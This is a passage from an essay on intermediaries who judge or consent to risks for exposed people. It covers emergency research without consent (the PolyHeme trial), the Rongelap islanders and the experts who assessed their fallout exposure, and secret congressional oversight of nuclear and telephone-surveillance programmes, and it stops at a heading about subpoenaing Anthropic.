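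Barry and colleagues' review includes an American study based on interviews with patients and relatives after an air-ambulance trial conducted under the rule. They generally accepted the enrolment without consent. That is reassuring, but it does not show that the consultation reached the patients before they were hurt, or that their opinions could have changed the trial.

### The PolyHeme trial

The best-known dispute over the rule concerned PolyHeme, an oxygen-carrying liquid that Northfield Laboratories made from haemoglobin, a protein in human red blood cells. Patients of any blood type can receive it, so an ambulance could carry it in place of the usual salt solution, which replaces lost fluid but carries no oxygen. *Human polymerized hemoglobin for the treatment of hemorrhagic shock* describes a trial of 714 badly injured patients at 29 urban trauma centres. Ambulance crews gave each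 patient either PolyHeme or salt solution, chosen at random. At the hospital, patients on salt solution received blood. Those on PolyHeme could continue to receive it, up to six units, for the first 12 hours after the injury before they were given blood.

Duke Health, one of the participating centres, told residents that people who did not want to take part had to notify the study site. They could do so only if they had heard of the trial, and a crew then had to recognise an objector who might be unconscious. In 1996 the FDA had mentioned bracelets as one way to record a refusal. San Diego Reader's *Bloody mess* (2007) reported that the trial had run in some of San Diego's poorest neighbourhoods, so the burden of opting out also fell on people who may have had little contact with researchers.

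Even people who heard about the trial may not have heard all the evidence. CIRCARE, an advocacy group, directed its readers to a February 2006 *Wall Street Journal* article about the tests continuing despite deaths from heart attacks. Anyone deciding whether to opt out would plausibly have wanted to know about those deaths.

In the trial, 46 of 349 patients on PolyHeme died (13.2%), against 36 of 365 in the comparison group (9.9%), according to Lepley, writing for Virginia Commonwealth University. The difference is not statistically significant, with z at about 1.4 against the usual threshold of 1.96. Northfield reported that the outcomes were similar, according to Duke Health, but the trial was too small to show that. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible with anything from about one fewer death per 100 patients on PolyHeme to eight more. At Virginia Commonwealth, two patients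 died on PolyHeme and five in the comparison group, the reverse of the national pattern. An ethics board that saw only its own hospital's results could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion, which is a good reason to have a committee that sees the results from every hospital.

FDAnews' *Deaths Reported Among Patients Given Northfield's Blood Substitute* reported Northfield's claim that most of the excess deaths were among people who should not have been in the trial under its own protocol. That might matter in judging how PolyHeme performs when doctors use it as intended. It is no defence of the waiver, because those patients also received an experimental product without consent and, by the company's account, did not meet the conditions for receiving it.

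Critics objected most strongly to what happened after patients reached hospital, and in 2006 three bioethicists published an open letter to ethics boards considering the trial. The treatment available in an ambulance without blood was plainly unsatisfactory. But the median journey took only 26 minutes, so most of the 12 hours passed in a hospital that could give blood. There, the rule required the researchers to show that blood itself was unproven or unsatisfactory for these patients. FDA had anticipated this problem in 1996, when it advised ethics boards to look more closely at trials that replaced standard treatment instead of adding to it.

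According to ITN (2007), Northfield wanted approval for PolyHeme where patients needed a transfusion and red cells were not available, and did not propose to use it interchangeably with blood. This helps explain why the trial withheld blood from patients who could have had it, to find out whether people could manage on PolyHeme for hours. The knowledge might have helped someone injured far from a hospital. The patient in a city trauma centre bore a risk largely for that person's benefit, a kind of risk that SACHRP would later say a proxy should rarely accept for someone else. Often there was no proxy, although the researchers had more time to find one the longer a patient stayed on PolyHeme.

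### Competent adults who lack the evidence

Proxy consent and the emergency rule are both for people who cannot decide for themselves. In defending the rule, FDA contrasted it with a lawsuit over radiation experiments in Cincinnati. The lawsuit concerned a failure to inform competent people, while the rule covered people who could not consent because of an emergency. The residents below the gas tank are competent but uninformed. They could weigh the danger against the jobs if the company published the failure rate. If being uninformed counted as being unable to consent, a company could avoid asking people by keeping them ignorant, much as a surgeon might sedate a patient and then ask the family.

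Doctors used to treat competent adults in a similar way. Appel cites a 1961 survey in which nearly 90% of American physicians said they often or always withheld a cancer diagnosis from the patient. Sometimes the family helped decide on treatment without the patient's knowledge. In an identical survey in 1979, nearly all physicians said they told patients the diagnosis. The doctors of 1961 may have sincerely believed they were acting in their patients' best interests, and some patients preferred not to know, but neither of these would show that a particular patient was unable to decide.

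Substituted judgement suits a town even less well. An inspectorate could try to permit whatever the residents would accept if they knew what it knew, but the residents would disagree with each other. If 70% would accept the tank, a decision to allow it would be wrong for the other 30%, which is about the error rate of a typical proxy. A prediction may be the best anyone can do for an unconscious patient, but the inspectorate can give residents the figures and ask them.

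Defenders of an intermediary can reply that individual consent is the wrong test for a shared risk, because a town cannot give every resident a veto. The emergency rule then looks like a promising model, because it lets researchers expose people to a risk without asking each of them.

But the tank would have trouble meeting the rule's conditions. Participants in an emergency trial must already be in mortal danger, and the treatment must offer them a prospect of direct benefit. Most residents are in no danger until the company fills the tank, and the jobs may go to people from elsewhere. The trial must also address a need that existing treatments do not meet, while the company could store its gas at another site for more money. Leaving is also harder for a resident, who may have to sell a house, than for a patient who wakes up and withdraws from the trial.

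The rule also requires much more openness than the company has offered. It lets the monitoring committee keep results confidential while the trial is running, but the public must hear about the risks and expected benefits before the trial starts and about the results when it ends. A company that followed the same rule would have to tell the town how often the valves failed and how many people a leak might kill, even if it kept the valve drawings secret.

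The authority for the waiver also came from outside the research team. Congress had authorised limited exceptions to consent. FDA published its proposal, received about 90 comments, 16 of them opposed, and answered the objections in print. Future patients could read the rule, argue against it and press their representatives to change it, though they did not individually agree to it. An inspectorate that decides for a town has a comparable mandate only if the townspeople can also read and change the law that lets it do so.

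## Rongelap: exposed islanders and the experts who spoke for them

In 1954, a United States nuclear test exposed the people of Rongelap, a coral atoll in the Marshall Islands, to radioactive fallout. The islanders had no vote in the United States, which administered the islands and tested nuclear weapons there from 1946 to 1958. Its Atomic Energy Commission held most of the evidence about the tests' effects and answered to a congressional committee that worked largely in secret. Over the next forty years, several groups of experts told the islanders or Congress how dangerous the atoll was. The islanders chose a few of these experts themselves, so the case gives some idea of what exposed people gain from choosing their own intermediary.

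### Fallout, evacuation and return

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, 130 miles from Rongelap, in the Castle Bravo test. *Report, Rongelap Reassessment Project* (Kohn, 1989) describes what followed. Fallout began to land on Rongelap about five hours later and kept falling for seven hours. It looked like snow, and children played in it. The military had moved the islanders away before earlier tests, but this time it gave no warning. Seven hours after the explosion, the test's commanders learned that a radiation recorder on a neighbouring atoll had gone off its scale. The Navy still took about 50 hours to collect the 64 people on Rongelap.

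By then each of them had received about 190 rem. A rem measures radiation dose by its biological effect, and American guidance later set a limit of 5 rem over 30 years for the general public. Two-thirds of them felt sick and about 70% developed skin lesions, but nobody died in the first 60 days.

The doctors badly underestimated the harm to the thyroid, a gland that absorbs iodine. The islanders had swallowed several radioactive forms of iodine in their food and water, but the first estimates counted only iodine-131. Later work put the dose to a man's thyroid at about 1,200 rem, including 130 from iodine-131 and 550 from the faster-decaying iodine-133. It put the dose to a one-year-old's thyroid at about 5,200 rem. By the end of 1974, doctors had found thyroid tumours in 17 of the 19 people they examined who had been under ten in 1954, and one of the 17 had cancer. They found tumours in only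 3 of 33 people who had been over 18, but two of those three had cancer.

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission decided that Rongelap was safe, and the islanders went home. The Commission had estimated that radiation from the ground would stay below the limit for the public, but Kohn judges that it had not properly assessed the radiation people would take in with their food. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which worked for the Commission, sent doctors once or twice a year and later measured the radioactive caesium in residents' bodies with a whole-body counter, which detects the radiation a person gives off. Kohn puts the dose from living on the island between 1957 and 1978 at 3.5 rem or less, a small fraction of the dose from Bravo.

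Residents had little reason to believe such figures. Most of the tumours appeared at least ten years after they had returned to an island they had been told was safe. The islanders accused the medical team of using them as guinea pigs and boycotted its services for part of 1972. Later in the decade they asked for an independent review of their health, which the government did not grant.

### The 1982 booklet

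In 1978 the Department of Energy, which had taken over the Commission's work, surveyed the northern Marshall Islands. Its ground team had seven days to sample nine of Rongelap's islands. The department published the results in 1982 as an illustrated booklet in Marshallese and English. The estimates were for a population of 233 on Rongelap Island. The most exposed might receive 400 millirem (mrem, thousandths of a rem) in a year, and the average would be at most 2,500 mrem over 30 years. About ten residents might die of cancers unrelated to the tests, and radiation from the tests might add 0.1 to 0.6 deaths. People who moved to Naen, in the north of the atoll, and ate its food might receive about five times as much radiation.

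These estimates are close to what Dougherty thinks a person needs to know to accept a risk. The Department of Energy presented the booklet in December 1982 at Majuro, the Marshallese capital. The *Transcription of Meeting Between DOE Representatives and Government Officials* (1982) lists Jeton Anjain, who represented Rongelap, among those present. An internal department memo from 1985 contains extracts from the discussion. When somebody asked how many cancers had appeared among Rongelap's people since the tests, William Bair, the booklet's senior author, answered, "I don't know." The booklet covered only the 30 years after the survey, which one Marshallese participant called "half the picture and the better half at that".

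The department also changed its advice at the meeting. It had told people not to eat crabs from the northern islands. Its spokesman, Roger Ray, now said they could eat some northern food but would be better off eating less, and he would not call any atoll safe or unsafe. He compared the decision to smoking or flying and said, "we do not want to be rule makers". One of the Marshallese pointed out that Ray had chosen to get on a plane, while the islanders had not chosen to have their land contaminated.

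Ray treated the islanders as adults who could weigh a risk, but he offered them a choice without answering their reasonable question about their past exposure. Tommy McCraw, a health physicist at the department who attended the meeting, wrote in the 1985 memo that the information existed and that failing to provide it "amounts to a coverup". He also believed the figure of 400 mrem a year was a mistake. Whole-body counts suggested less than 100 if people avoided northern food. As far as he knew, the department had never corrected the booklet.

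Kohn found another mistake. The booklet said its estimates were for a diet of local food only, but the calculations included imported food brought regularly by a supply ship. This mistake made Rongelap look safer than it was, whereas the other had made it look more dangerous. A resident who understood every word of the booklet would still have been misinformed.

On 21 May 1985 the first of about 300 people left Rongelap on the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship. They settled on Mejatto, a small island in Kwajalein Atoll. McCraw thought they had judged the risk for themselves and rejected it, exactly as the department had told them to do.

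Two months later Brookhaven checked its medical records for signs that living on Rongelap had harmed people who had not been exposed to the 1954 fallout. Surgeons had removed thyroid nodules from 4 of the 58 who had lived there for less than three years and from 2 of the 29 who had lived there for more than 15, about 7% of each group. The comparison is mildly reassuring, but it included so few people that it could easily have missed a moderate increase, and it came too late to help anyone decide whether to leave.

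### The referee and the islanders' consultants

Congress responded in the Compact of Free Association Act of 1985, which set out new relations between the United States and the Marshall Islands. Under the act, the Marshallese government would choose a qualified scientist after consulting the people of Rongelap. The scientist would examine whether the department's data were adequate and fully supported what the booklet said about living on Rongelap Island. If the data were inadequate or did not fully support the booklet's conclusions, the Marshallese government would commission a complete survey, for which Congress authorised money.

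The government chose Henry Kohn, an emeritus professor of radiation biology at Harvard who already chaired a committee on restoring Bikini. He started in August 1987 and recruited ten consultants. The Rongelap people nominated three of them: Rosalie Bertell, a biometrician who ran a public health institute in Toronto, and two specialists in environmental radioactivity, Ute Boikat and Bernd Franke.

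Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had supplied the booklet's data, gave Kohn newer measurements, and Brookhaven gave him its whole-body counts, which the booklet had ignored. In December 1987 a German scientist collected soil, plants and meat while Anjain, by then a senator, watched. Kohn had the samples analysed by Livermore, two laboratories in Germany and one in Berkeley. Their results agreed, which is good evidence that Livermore had not falsified its measurements. Kohn had no such check on Brookhaven's whole-body counts.

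The two American laboratories estimated doses in different ways. Livermore multiplied the amount of each food in an assumed diet by the radioactivity of that food. Using this method, Kohn estimated that an adult would take in 3,400 picocuries (a very small unit of radioactivity) of caesium a day. Each daily picocurie adds 0.00037 rem over 30 years, so caesium in food would contribute about 1.26 rem to a total from all sources of 1.8 rem for 1990 to 2020. Brookhaven measured the caesium that people had absorbed, so it did not have to assume a diet, and its data gave about half as much, 0.91 rem. Both figures were well below the American guide of 5 rem. Kohn calculated that if 500 people each received 1.9 rem, radiation would cause about 0.24 deaths from cancer.

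Plutonium was harder to assess. Brookhaven's 1981 tests of residents' urine implied doses that might differ between people by a factor of 1,000. Somebody would have had to eat more than five kilograms of clams every day to maintain the highest level recorded. Kohn wrote that something was "radically wrong" with either the method or his understanding of the body, and asked for new tests. He also lacked data on infants. Peace Corps volunteers had recorded what 21 young children on other atolls ate on two separate days. From this, Kohn concluded that the infant dose was probably not excessive but needed more study.

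Kohn was nevertheless willing to give an early answer. On 10 April 1988, he wrote to his consultants that the dose to infants was not altogether clear and that it would be unwise to rush to meet a deadline (Kohn 1988). Ten days later, with a congressional hearing approaching, his *Preliminary Report, Rongelap Reassessment Project* (Kohn 1988) concluded from the adult doses that people could already resettle Rongelap Island under certain conditions. Bertell and Franke objected strongly, and he printed their comments in full.

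Franke worked at the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), a private consultancy near Washington. IEER's *Dissenting Statement to Preliminary Report, Rongelap Reassessment Project* (1988) argued that the data behind the booklet were inadequate, that its conclusions were wrong and that doses might exceed the permitted level. Kohn accepted some of this, describing the original sampling as barely adequate because the Livermore team had measured 21 coconuts but only one breadfruit and one chicken. But he thought the newer data had made up for it.

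The dispute was partly legal. Franke said the legal test was only whether the evidence available in 1982 justified the 1982 conclusions. If it did not, the islanders were entitled to a complete survey. Kohn considered it more efficient to use everything known by 1988, and the Marshallese government agreed to let him. His approach was a sensible way to find out whether the island was safe. It also meant that the department could produce a poorly supported booklet and avoid the complete survey Congress had required in that case, because later evidence happened to support the booklet's conclusion.

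Anjain and Rongelap's mayor at first told Kohn that his preliminary report was a great service, because they read it as proof that the Department of Energy had misled them. In June 1988 they wrote to him again, saying that his study was losing credibility. Franke, the islanders' consultant, had asked Kohn for documents about the plutonium tests, and Kohn had referred him to an official at the department. Brookhaven referred him to the same official, and by late June he had received nothing. The islanders had been promised an independent review, but the department that had imposed the risk still controlled what their consultant could read.

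They also complained that Kohn had not forwarded Bertell's report on the islanders' health to Congress, and Kohn replied that the report was not good enough. Bertell believed that living on Rongelap had altered residents' blood counts, and a pathologist she consulted had suggested that long exposure might be the cause. Kohn pointed out that one of the counts had been low before the residents returned to the island and had then risen to normal. Another had fallen by a similar amount among people on Majuro who had never lived on Rongelap. According to Kohn, the pathologist then agreed that the data showed nothing definite. These are strong objections to Bertell's argument, but Kohn could have attached them to her report and forwarded it. Bertell presented her case herself the following year in *A report to the U.S. Congress on the health problems of Rongelap* (1989).

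The islanders' letter was wrong on at least one point, if Kohn's account is correct. In it, they accused another of his consultants, John Dunster, of helping to cover up a 1957 reactor accident at Windscale in Britain. Dunster said he had been working 150 miles away and had played no part in the official report.

None of the consultants read the final version of Kohn's report, which he submitted in July 1988. It found Rongelap Island safe for adults who ate the same mixture of local and imported food as before, and advised against gathering food on the northern islands. A corrected edition in 1989 added, of the islanders, that it was "essential that they be satisfied before they return". The Rongelap side wanted Congress to pay $6.6 million for an 18-month study of the whole atoll and everyone's health. Kohn told a House subcommittee that the study was unnecessary and would delay the return.

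Later evidence on some of the open questions favoured him. Robison and Phillips (1989), in *Estimates of the Radiological Dose from Ingestion of 137Cs and 90Sr*, calculated doses for infants and children, which Kohn told Congress were reassuring. But the work came from Livermore, and Robison had supplied the field data for the booklet. By May 1990 Brookhaven had traced the strange plutonium results mainly to contaminated urine samples. The first 60 new samples suggested that plutonium contributed no more than 5% of the total dose. Franke had been right in 1988 that the plutonium problem was unresolved, but it was apparently much less serious than the old readings had suggested.

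### A stricter limit

In 1992 the United States and the Marshall Islands agreed on conditions for resettlement. The central condition, described in the National Research Council's *Radiological Assessments for the Resettlement of Rongelap* (1994), was that nobody who returned and ate only local food should receive a calculated dose of more than 100 mrem a year above the natural background. This time the islanders' own representatives signed the terms. The text of the agreement, which the National Research Council reprinted, names Rongelap's local government council as a party.

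The agreement's terms were much stricter than the test Kohn had used. His guide of 5 rem in 30 years, or about 170 mrem a year, applied to the population in general. The agreement set a lower number and applied it to the most exposed resident. It also covered people who went without imported food, as Rongelap's residents might have to if the supply ship stopped coming or they could not afford its goods.

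The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the department's work at the department's request. Its committee visited the laboratories and met Rongelap's leaders on Mejatto. It praised Livermore's sampling but criticised the department for leaving so much of its work in unpublished internal reports. It also found that the dietary surveys were not good enough to establish either the people's current diet or a traditional one. The table converts the main estimates to average doses per year.

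| Estimate for adults on Rongelap Island | Diet used | Average dose from fallout, mrem a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 booklet, for 1978–2008 | Described as local only, calculated as local and imported | 83 |
| Kohn, from Livermore's data, for 1990–2020 | Local and imported | 60 |
| Kohn, from Brookhaven's data, for 1990–2020 | What residents had actually eaten | 30 |
| National Research Council, for 1995 | Local and imported | 29 |
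| National Research Council, for 1995 | Local only | 92–106 |

With imported food, the Council's estimate is almost the same as the lower of Kohn's two, and small compared with the 222 mrem a year that residents would receive from natural sources. Without imported food, the average resident would be at about the agreed limit, so many people would exceed it. The experts had more or less agreed on how radioactive the island was, but whether it was safe depended largely on whether residents should have to rely on a ship.

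The committee would have preferred a more conventional limit, because it is very hard to calculate the dose of the most exposed person in a small community, where someone may suddenly start eating many coconut crabs. But it could not change the agreement, so it recommended giving "no categorical assurances" that everyone would stay below 100 mrem. If the islanders chose to return anyway, it advised them to get about half their calories from imported food at first and to spread potassium fertiliser, which reduces the caesium that plants take up. It also recommended measuring every resident's caesium once a year and keeping the northern islands off limits for food.

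Workers have since built houses on Rongelap Island, removed soil around the village and applied the fertiliser, but most of the community has not moved back. Livermore took over the whole-body counting in the late 1990s and has reported doses far below the limit among people living or working on the island. In 2019 a team from Columbia University reported elevated radiation on Naen and warned that it mattered for decisions about resettlement.

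These findings can be reconciled because contamination varies across the atoll. Kohn's report put radiation from the ground on the most contaminated northern islands, including Naen, at up to 264 mrem a year in 1978. Caesium-137 decays by half every 30 years, so decay alone would have reduced this to about 105 mrem by 2018, still above the agreed limit even without counting radiation from food. On Rongelap Island, the same rate of decay would have reduced the dose from 28 mrem to about 11. A whole-body count can show that a person living in the cleaned-up village has absorbed little caesium, but not what would happen to a family that collected crabs and birds in the north, as Rongelap's people used to do.

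### What the islanders gained from their own experts

The Department of Energy and its laboratories had the best equipment and decades of measurements, but they worked for the government that had caused the contamination. The islanders had no say in appointing them and could not make them answer questions. The science was often good, and Brookhaven's whole-body counts were probably the most reliable evidence anyone had about doses after 1957. But the counts did little to reassure people whom the same institutions had misinformed about their thyroids.

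Kohn had a better claim to speak for the islanders, since the law required consultation with them before the Marshallese government chose him. He could compare laboratories and publish criticism of the department. But he saw himself as a referee, and he complained that the islanders expected a judge to be either for them or against them. The senator's letter described the islanders as Kohn's clients. A referee can serve clients well by giving them only an honest verdict, but the islanders had hoped for somebody who would also pursue their questions.

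Franke and Bertell did pursue them. They had the islanders' trust but the poorest access to the evidence, and Bertell's blood-count argument shows that an expert chosen by exposed people can be wrong. Such an expert may also be tempted to find what the clients already believe. That temptation need not arise where the risk-imposer has said the same thing first. The people of Bikini asked for an independent review of their own atoll, which the department had already concluded was unsafe, and *Radiation-induced risk of resettling Bikini atoll* (1982) gave practically the same dose estimates as the department.

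There is little evidence that any of these experts gave ordinary residents a better understanding of the risk. The senator complained that Kohn had held no briefings for the community when he finished his study. Kohn complained to Congress that discussion was confined to "one or two political leaders and their paid consultants". Both complaints may have been fair. The islanders' consultants wrote mainly for Kohn and Congress, in technical English, and nobody seems to have surveyed residents about what they knew.

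The consultants probably did more for the islanders' bargaining position. They kept the plutonium dispute open until Brookhaven had repeated its tests, and they pressed for a study of the whole atoll when the law covered one island. The 1992 agreement set a limit based on the diet the islanders might actually have to eat. It is impossible to say how much of this the consultants achieved, because the 1985 departure had already embarrassed Washington. Franke went on to work for the resettlement project, where he produced evidence on questions he had once had to ask the department about. *Effects of Nuclear Weapons Testing in the Marshall Islands (Rongelap Resettlement Project)* (Franke, 1994) lists his reports there, which covered plutonium in the bones of dead residents, future doses estimated from old body counts, and a diet of local food only.

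While the experts disagreed, the islanders could stay away from Rongelap without first settling the plutonium question, and nobody could make them return by certifying the island safe. Dougherty's view that refusal needs less information than consent fits their position well, because people with good reason to distrust an assurance may decline to rely on it even if it later turns out to be roughly correct. But refusing meant remaining on Mejatto, and in 1988 their senator and mayor described living conditions there as deplorable.

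## Elected representatives who may know but not tell

Unlike the people of Rongelap, American voters could elect representatives in Washington, a few of whom were allowed to read the government's nuclear secrets. Elected representatives have advantages as intermediaries because exposed people choose them, the law gives them some power to stop things, and the next election gives them a reason to be careful. But representatives who read secret evidence usually have to keep it to themselves, so voters must judge their work without seeing it. The United States has tried this arrangement with nuclear energy and telephone surveillance.

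### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued over whether representatives should be delegates, who follow voters' wishes, or trustees, who use their own judgement about what is best for voters. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would use his own judgement. Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), thought each side was partly right. In her account, representatives act in the interests of the people they represent and stay responsive to them. They may sometimes go against voters' wishes, but they then owe voters a good explanation of why those wishes conflict with the voters' interests.

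Representatives will find it hard to act as delegates on a secret matter, because voters have no wishes about a programme they have never heard of. Voters may want, in general, to be safe from terrorists and to keep their phone calls private, but these wishes do not settle what to do when the two conflict. Acting as a trustee is easier. A councillor could read the confidential file on the gas tank and vote against the tank for the town's sake. But if the councillor voted for it and the residents were angry, the councillor could not give them the explanation Pitkin requires.

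### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946 to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons and, later, nuclear power. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the committee's unusual powers. Its 18 members, nine from each chamber, handled every bill on nuclear energy. The law required the Commission to keep them "fully and currently informed", and they had access to restricted data that other committees could not see. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years but did not know how many nuclear weapons the military had or where they were until he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

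The committee could check what the Commission told it. The committee employed about 20 people at a time when the law limited most committees to four professional and six clerical staff, and it could borrow experts from the agencies. It could also block appointments and plans. Its senators held the hearings on new commissioners, and they agreed to confirm John McCone as the Commission's chairman only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run it. From 1951 the Commission had to notify the committee 30 days before sharing restricted data with another country, which gave the committee time to stop the plan. Later laws extended this arrangement to other decisions.

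The committee used much of this power to push for more nuclear energy. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied it in 1961, thought its essence was a "positive sense of mission". From late 1949 it urged a cautious Commission to expand its programmes, and in 1955 it tried to speed up the development of civilian reactors. It also defended the Commission's budget against other members of Congress. Symington was shocked by how closely the committee worked with the Commission and the Pentagon. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

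The committee often led the agency it was meant to watch, so this was not an ordinary case of capture. Its members believed that bombs and reactors were good for the country. A trustee is entitled to strong opinions, but it was a problem that nearly everyone with access to the evidence shared this one. Other members of Congress knew too little to argue, and they almost always followed the committee when it was united. The House and Senate usually vote on separate bills and then negotiate over the differences, but the committee sent both chambers the same bill. Only four of its annual bills on the Commission's work ever needed a formal negotiation, and the negotiators then came from the committee.

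The committee did sometimes hear evidence in public. In 1957 one of its subcommittees held long public hearings on fallout, at which scientists disagreed about the danger. Voters probably learned more from those hearings than from anything the committee concluded in private.

By the early 1970s, critics complained that the Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and some of the committee's own members had begun to worry about public health. Congress broke up the Commission in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977. So voters' representatives could get rid of a failing intermediary, but doing so took thirty years. The complaints that ended the committee were largely about reactor safety, nuclear waste and the spread of weapons to other countries, which people could discuss without access to restricted data.

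### Who knew about the telephone records

When Congress set up its two intelligence committees in the 1970s, it gave them the same right to be "fully and currently informed". One of the programmes they oversaw collected records of most Americans' telephone calls. The *Guardian* revealed the programme on 5 June 2013, using documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) explains how the programme worked and what Congress had known. The Board, an independent federal agency, had access to the classified files.

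The NSA collected the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. A secret court renewed the NSA's permission about every 90 days under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand records that were "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued that practically all call records were relevant, a reading the Board thought nobody could have guessed from the text. Congress extended the section in 2010 and in May 2011. The table shows what people could read before the 2011 vote.

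| Who | What they could read |
|---|---|
| Members of the intelligence and judiciary committees | The court's first order, the government's application and a five-page briefing paper |
| Other senators | The briefing paper |
| Other House members | No document, though officials could brief them |
| The public | The text of the law |

Senators had to read the paper in a secure room within a limited time. They could not copy it or take their notes away. Their personal staff could not get the necessary security clearance, so a senator who was not on one of the committees usually had to work out what it meant without expert help.

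The paper contained no legal analysis. It revealed that the court's orders covered "substantially all" of the calls that certain companies handled, but not how much one search could expose. Analysts who looked up a suspect's number could see the full calling records of every number within two steps of it. If each telephone had been in contact with 75 others, that would be 75 × 75, or about 5,600 numbers. The paper mentioned compliance problems but omitted the court's 2009 finding that the NSA's systems had never been adequately designed to follow the court's rules.

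The government later argued that Congress had approved the programme by extending the law. The Board rejected this, partly because most members of Congress had never been allowed to read the interpretation they had supposedly approved. It added that such approval would leave the public unable to know what the law was, let alone change it.

### What Senator Wyden could say

Ron Wyden, a senator from Oregon, sat on the intelligence committee and knew about the programme. He objected to it but could not describe it in public or reveal that the government's interpretation of the Patriot Act covered Americans' telephone records. On 26 May 2011, during the debate on the extension, he warned the Senate that when Americans discovered how their government had secretly interpreted the Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry".

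At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". Wyden's staff had sent Clapper the question the day before. Wyden knew the answer was wrong, but he could not correct it in public without revealing the secret. Clapper apologised after Snowden's disclosures.

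Wyden could have revealed the programme on the Senate floor, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. But the Senate can expel a member who reveals secrets, and a senator who does it alone overrules everyone else's judgement of the danger. The Senate's rules also let the intelligence committee vote to publish classified information, subject to a vote of the whole Senate if the president objects, but Wyden did not have the votes.

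When Oregon re-elected Wyden in November 2010, his voters could not have known what he was doing about the programme. Voters in other states could not blame senators who had supported it.

### What changed in 2013

A week after the first article, 13 senators asked the Board for an unclassified report so that Congress and the public could have a "long overdue debate". In July the House voted 217 to 205 against an amendment to stop the programme. The Board reported in January 2014 that the programme had no sound basis in Section 215. Its majority also found that the programme had shown only limited value, though two of the five members disagreed, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme.

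The next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. Telephone companies kept the records, and the government needed the court's approval to obtain those connected to a specific term, such as a suspect's number. The Act also required the government to publish or summarise the court's important rulings, and it created a panel of outside lawyers who could argue before the court, much as the Board had proposed. The House passed the Act by 338 votes to 88, four years after voting 250 to 153 to extend Section 215 unchanged.

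The intelligence committees had known about the programme for years, so they learned little from the *Guardian*. Most of the pressure for change came from people who had just found out. The court ruling mattered too, though the plaintiffs could hardly have won without the leak. Section 215 was also about to expire, which forced Congress to vote.

An overseer trying to decide as the public would might predict early opinion of a program but miss how that opinion changes after months of argument. In July 2013, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans approved of the government's collection of telephone and internet data and 44% disapproved. The committees' defenders could cite this as evidence that the committees had judged public opinion correctly. By January 2014, 40% approved and 53% disapproved.

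### Can voters authorise secrecy?

Dennis Thompson argues in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that voters can approve of secrecy without learning the secrets. People can agree that the police may use unmarked cars, for example, without knowing which cars they are. The public must be able to debate the decision to keep something secret, and a government can limit the secrecy by publishing the outline of a policy or releasing the details later. This is the strongest argument for letting representatives see what voters cannot. The voters' approval resembles the consent that patients give to a trial's monitoring committee.

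The telephone programme fails Thompson's test. Americans knew that intelligence agencies kept secrets, but not that the government had secretly interpreted a public law to cover their own calls. Secrecy News' *Privacy Board Urges New Criteria for Secrecy* (2014) concluded that Americans were wrongly denied the chance to accept or refuse the programme. The government could have announced that it collected nearly everyone's call records and explained when analysts could search them, without naming any suspects. Officials feared that terrorists would then avoid the telephone. That is a real drawback, but President Obama still thought a modified programme was worth having in 2014, after the original had become public knowledge.

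Rahul Sagar, whose 2007 paper drew on Thompson, is more doubtful about representatives in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). He argues that putting legislators in charge of secrets leaves voters with a similar problem, because they cannot see whether the legislators are using their access well. Legislators might be lazy, help the president hide a mistake, or leak selectively to hurt an opponent. Sagar concludes that democracies have to rely partly on unauthorised leaks, even though nobody elects the leakers and they may reveal too much. The telephone case supports him. Snowden took documents on many other programmes, and voters had no say in which of them became public.

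Voters can still learn something from oversight if the overseers are free to disagree in public. Wyden's warning was vague, but it revealed that a senator who had read the secret interpretation was alarmed by it. Voters would have learned more if the committee had published how many of its members objected. Publishing that number would not have met Dougherty's requirement that people roughly understand a risk before they consent to it, but it might have led more voters to ask questions before 2013.

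Representatives have a better claim to act for exposed people than an inspector hired by the company, because they have a mandate and voters can remove them. But voters cannot hold representatives to account for decisions about secret programmes, so on those decisions a representative is not much more accountable than an unelected official.

### Panels of ordinary citizens

Citizens chosen by lot might be more trustworthy than politicians. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren, in *Two Trust-Based Uses of Minipublics in Democratic Systems* (2012), propose that panels of such citizens can serve as "trusted information proxies" for people who have no time to study every public question themselves. Panel members have no campaigns to pay for or political careers to protect, and they are much like the people who rely on them. In 2004 a panel of 160 citizens in British Columbia spent most of a year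 on electoral reform and recommended a new voting system. In the referendum that followed, 57.7% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% it needed, and surveys suggested that people who knew about the panel were more likely to vote yes.

Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that following such a panel means deferring blindly to people one cannot control. The members start out resembling other citizens, but their opinions may change as they learn things the others have not. A voter has no particular reason to think she would have sided with the panel's majority, and she cannot vote the panel out.

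MacKenzie and Warren's reply is good in a case like British Columbia's, where anyone could read the panel's reasons and vote against its advice, but it is weaker when the evidence is secret. Suppose 30 townspeople, drawn by lot, read the file on the gas tank and promised not to reveal it. If they announced only that the tank was acceptable, their neighbours would be deferring blindly, as Lafont fears. If they could publish the failure rate, their vote and the minority's reasons, the neighbours would have something to judge, and a vote of 26 to 4 would be more informative than one of 16 to 14. The panel would then report to the town, which could still make the decision itself.

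Lafont thinks elected representatives are different because citizens keep some control over them. But that control depends on knowing what the representatives do. In 2011, voters who trusted the intelligence committees on telephone records were deferring about as blindly as if they had trusted a secret panel.

### The proposal to subpoena Anthropic

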